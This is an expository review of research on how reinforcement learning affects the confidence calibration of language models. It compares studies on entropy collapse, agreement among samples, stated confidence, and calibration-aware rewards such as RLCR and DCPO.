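A reward based only on correctness favors certainty even where the evidence is mixed. Suppose that for one type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. Sampling from that model would average a reward of 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always answering A would average 0.60. The reward is therefore highest for a model whose samples all agree, even though they are right only 60% of the time.

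Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make a stronger claim. They state that without an entropy bonus, any policy with the highest expected reward gives all its probability to one complete answer, reasoning included. Their proof runs as follows:

1. The expected reward is the total probability of all correct answers, which is a linear function of the individual probabilities.
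2. A linear function over the set of probability distributions reaches its maximum at a corner of that set, where a single answer has a probability of 1.
3. The reward at that corner is highest if the answer is correct.

The proof shows that such an optimum exists, but it doesn't rule out others. If a problem has two correct solutions, a model that uses each half the time also earns the full reward. Models tend toward one solution because training raises the probability of already common solutions faster.

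A model at this optimum would not be overconfident on its training problems, because it would be certain and correct. Ma and colleagues explain the errors on other problems by noting that a model's probabilities change smoothly with the question, while the correct answer can change abruptly. A model that is nearly certain of its answer to one problem will be nearly certain of the same answer to a close variant, even if one changed number makes that answer wrong.

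### Confidence during reinforcement learning

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with its reasoning mode switched off, and tested it on AIME 2024 with eight samples per problem. Mean confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. Their overconfidence measure, which is ECE restricted to the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already heavily overconfident before GRPO, which made the overconfidence somewhat worse.

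The exact confidence values are hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of an answer's token probabilities, but for a 1,000-token answer to score 0.88, the average token would need a probability of about 99.99%. They may have adjusted for answer length.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tests the link with entropy more directly. It compares GRPO runs on the same 7-billion-parameter model with four weights on an entropy bonus, one of them negative to speed up entropy collapse. Runs with lower entropy had a higher average log-probability per token, for both right and wrong responses. This follows almost directly from the definition of entropy.

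Before GRPO training, the model generally gave right responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. Training narrowed this gap, especially in runs with lower entropy, so sequence probability became a poorer guide to which responses were right.

### Reasoning models on trivia questions

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, measured calibration outside mathematics. They asked each model every TriviaQA question ten times and measured its confidence by how often its answers agreed with the majority answer. The table compares four reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts.

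| Reasoning model | Training | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1, 32B | SFT, then RL | 0.146 | 0.120 | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| DeepMath-Zero, 7B | RL only | 0.114 | 0.156 | 54.5% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | SFT only | 0.112 | 0.127 | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3, 14B | SFT only | 0.110 | 0.183 | 60.6% | 62.3% |

Calibration got worse after RL alone or SFT alone and improved after both. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence of training protects calibration, but only one pair supports this, and the models differ in developer, size and data.

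Narrowing also doesn't explain all the losses. DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points of accuracy while its ECE rose by only four points, so its samples probably agreed less often than before. One reason may be that the model got stuck repeating the same thought in 15% of its wrong responses. Qwen3-14B fits the overconfidence account better, because its ECE rose sharply even though its accuracy improved slightly.

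Yao and colleagues also report that the internal states of the RL-only and SFT-only models lost information about uncertainty, as measured by small classifiers called probes. But nine of the ten probe accuracies they list are identical to the TriviaQA accuracies elsewhere in the paper. This suggests a copying error, so the figures can't support the conclusion.

### Does written reasoning make wrong answers agree?

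*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolated the effect of writing out the reasoning by comparing the same Qwen3 models with and without a chain of reasoning. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem from models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five test sets, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched.

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, for example, the rate for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 38% to 51%. Models also fail on fewer and different problems when they reason, which could have caused the increase. But when Althoubi compared only problems on which each mode had made at least two errors, the rate still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

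Reasoning also lowered the share of problems that most samples got wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. A user who relies on agreement therefore sees fewer wrong answers, but those that remain are harder to detect. Because both modes use the same trained weights, the experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from training.

A detector that looks for disagreement between samples can't catch an error that every sample repeats. Althoubi cites a study by Tan and colleagues that separated errors repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. A detector based on how much the samples differed in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 on the errors that varied and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on the repeated ones.

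In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high sequence probability for the final answer predicted that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. The reasoning usually determines the final answer before the model writes it, so the probability of those last tokens may reveal little about whether the reasoning was sound.

Agreement is still informative in reasoning models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared it with stated confidence for three reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table shows average AUROC.

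| Confidence signal | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Average of both signals, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Two samples can only agree or disagree, which partly explains the low scores in the second row. Averaging agreement and stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight.

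How well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones varied a lot between tests. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, agreement over eight samples had an AUROC of 0.88 on AIME but only 0.60 on the much easier GSM8K. In a separate comparison, agreement was less informative when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. Del and colleagues did not test the models from before reasoning training, so their results don't show how much that training reduced the value of agreement.

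### Stated confidence and rising accuracy

RLVR can lower the ECE of stated confidence even while the model becomes more overconfident in its wrong answers. For example, if a model always states 95% confidence and training raises its accuracy from 60% to 65%, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.30, although its stated confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers.

Three studies show this effect: *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). The last column of the table gives results for RLCR, a training method that also rewards calibration.

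| Study and tests | Accuracy before | Accuracy after RLVR | ECE before | ECE after RLVR | ECE after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Same models, other subjects | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 59.3% | 64.2% | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Same models, other subjects | 45.4% | 43.9% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
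| Lee and Lee, mathematics | 55.6% | 66.6% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Same models, other subjects | 51.4% | 47.2% | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The other two studies trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and Wang and colleagues started with a model that could already reason. In all three studies, ECE fell as accuracy rose on tests similar to the training data. ECE went up on other subjects, where accuracy barely changed or fell.

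On HotpotQA, ECE fell entirely because the model's answers became more accurate, even though its confidence became less informative. If a model is overconfident throughout, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average confidence. That sum rose from about 93% to 100% with training, and AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, so the trained model evidently gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%, whether the answer was right or wrong.

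Stated confidence was already too high before this training. Wang and colleagues found that three released models, including Qwen3-8B, stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and stayed close to a few high values even when their answers were wrong. None of the three studies tests whether a loss of variety in the answers raised stated confidence further.

### Training the stated number

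RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) has the model write a confidence q after its answer, and pays

reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome. One might worry that a model could earn more by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that it can't, and the argument is short:

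1. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. The average of (q − z)² is (q − p)² + p(1 − p).
2. The expected reward is therefore p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p² − (q − p)².
3. Whatever the answer, this is largest when q equals p. The reward is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some other penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer certain to be wrong would score 0 if the model stated zero confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

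In the table above, RLCR had a much lower ECE than RLVR on every set of tests. On HotpotQA its accuracy was 62.1%, almost the same as RLVR's. The formula doesn't reward varied answers. A model that gives the same best answer every time and states its true chance of being right earns the maximum reward.

One of Damani and colleagues' baselines is the clearest evidence that calibration can improve without more varied samples. They left the RLVR model unchanged and trained a second model to judge its answers, so the distribution of answers stayed exactly as narrow. ECE on HotpotQA still fell from 0.37 to 0.07, and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.66. On other subjects, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

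ReDoubt, a related method in Wang and colleagues' comparison, starts from a model trained with RLVR and tunes only its stated confidence, not its reasoning. ECE was 0.17 in mathematics and 0.24 on other subjects, compared with 0.32 and 0.52 for RLVR, and accuracy was about the same. RLCR is weaker evidence on this point because it trains answers and confidence together, so it could also change how varied the answers are.

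Correcting sequence probability is harder because it means making the model's favored answers less likely. Ma and colleagues prove that if a model is overconfident, but more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, the update that improves calibration conflicts with the one that improves accuracy. Their method, DCPO, avoids this conflict by having the model state its confidence as a number. The correctness reward updates only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward updates only the tokens of the stated number.

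DCPO's target for the number combines whether that rollout was correct with the share of the group that was correct. On five mathematics benchmarks, it reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched GRPO's accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DCPO's ECE was a similar 0.12 in mathematics but 0.32 in other subjects.

RL-ARC is designed to reduce this weakness on unfamiliar subjects. The model outputs separate confidences for its reasoning and its answer. When the answer is right, the reward penalizes any difference between the two. When the answer is wrong, the reward also penalizes confidence in the reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, ECE on other subjects was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for RLCR, and accuracy in mathematics was within half a point of RLVR's.

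*CALIBER* separates a model's chance of solving a problem from the chance that a particular answer is right, which a single confidence score can conflate. The model states one confidence before reasoning, and training compares it with the share of rollouts that solve the problem. It states another after answering, and training compares that with whether the answer is right. The first confidence estimates how often the model would succeed over many attempts, without the need to sample them.

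Variety in the stated confidence values does help these methods. Reinforcement learning does little for values that the model seldom writes, just as it does little for rare solutions, so a model that nearly always writes 95% can hardly learn to write 40%. Wang and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on its own responses, relabeled with confidence values spread evenly over the range. With this step, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.09 rather than 0.14 in mathematics and 0.18 rather than 0.31 on other subjects, with slightly higher accuracy.

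Training a model to state its confidence can also improve voting. Damani and colleagues found that, after RLCR, weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence beat plain majority voting on average over seven test sets. In models without such training, Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, and none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test set reliably beat a plain vote.

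Developers who want agreement among a model's samples to indicate correctness have to change the samples. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a reward that makes correct answers similar and keeps wrong ones varied, so that unanimous agreement is again evidence that an answer is right.
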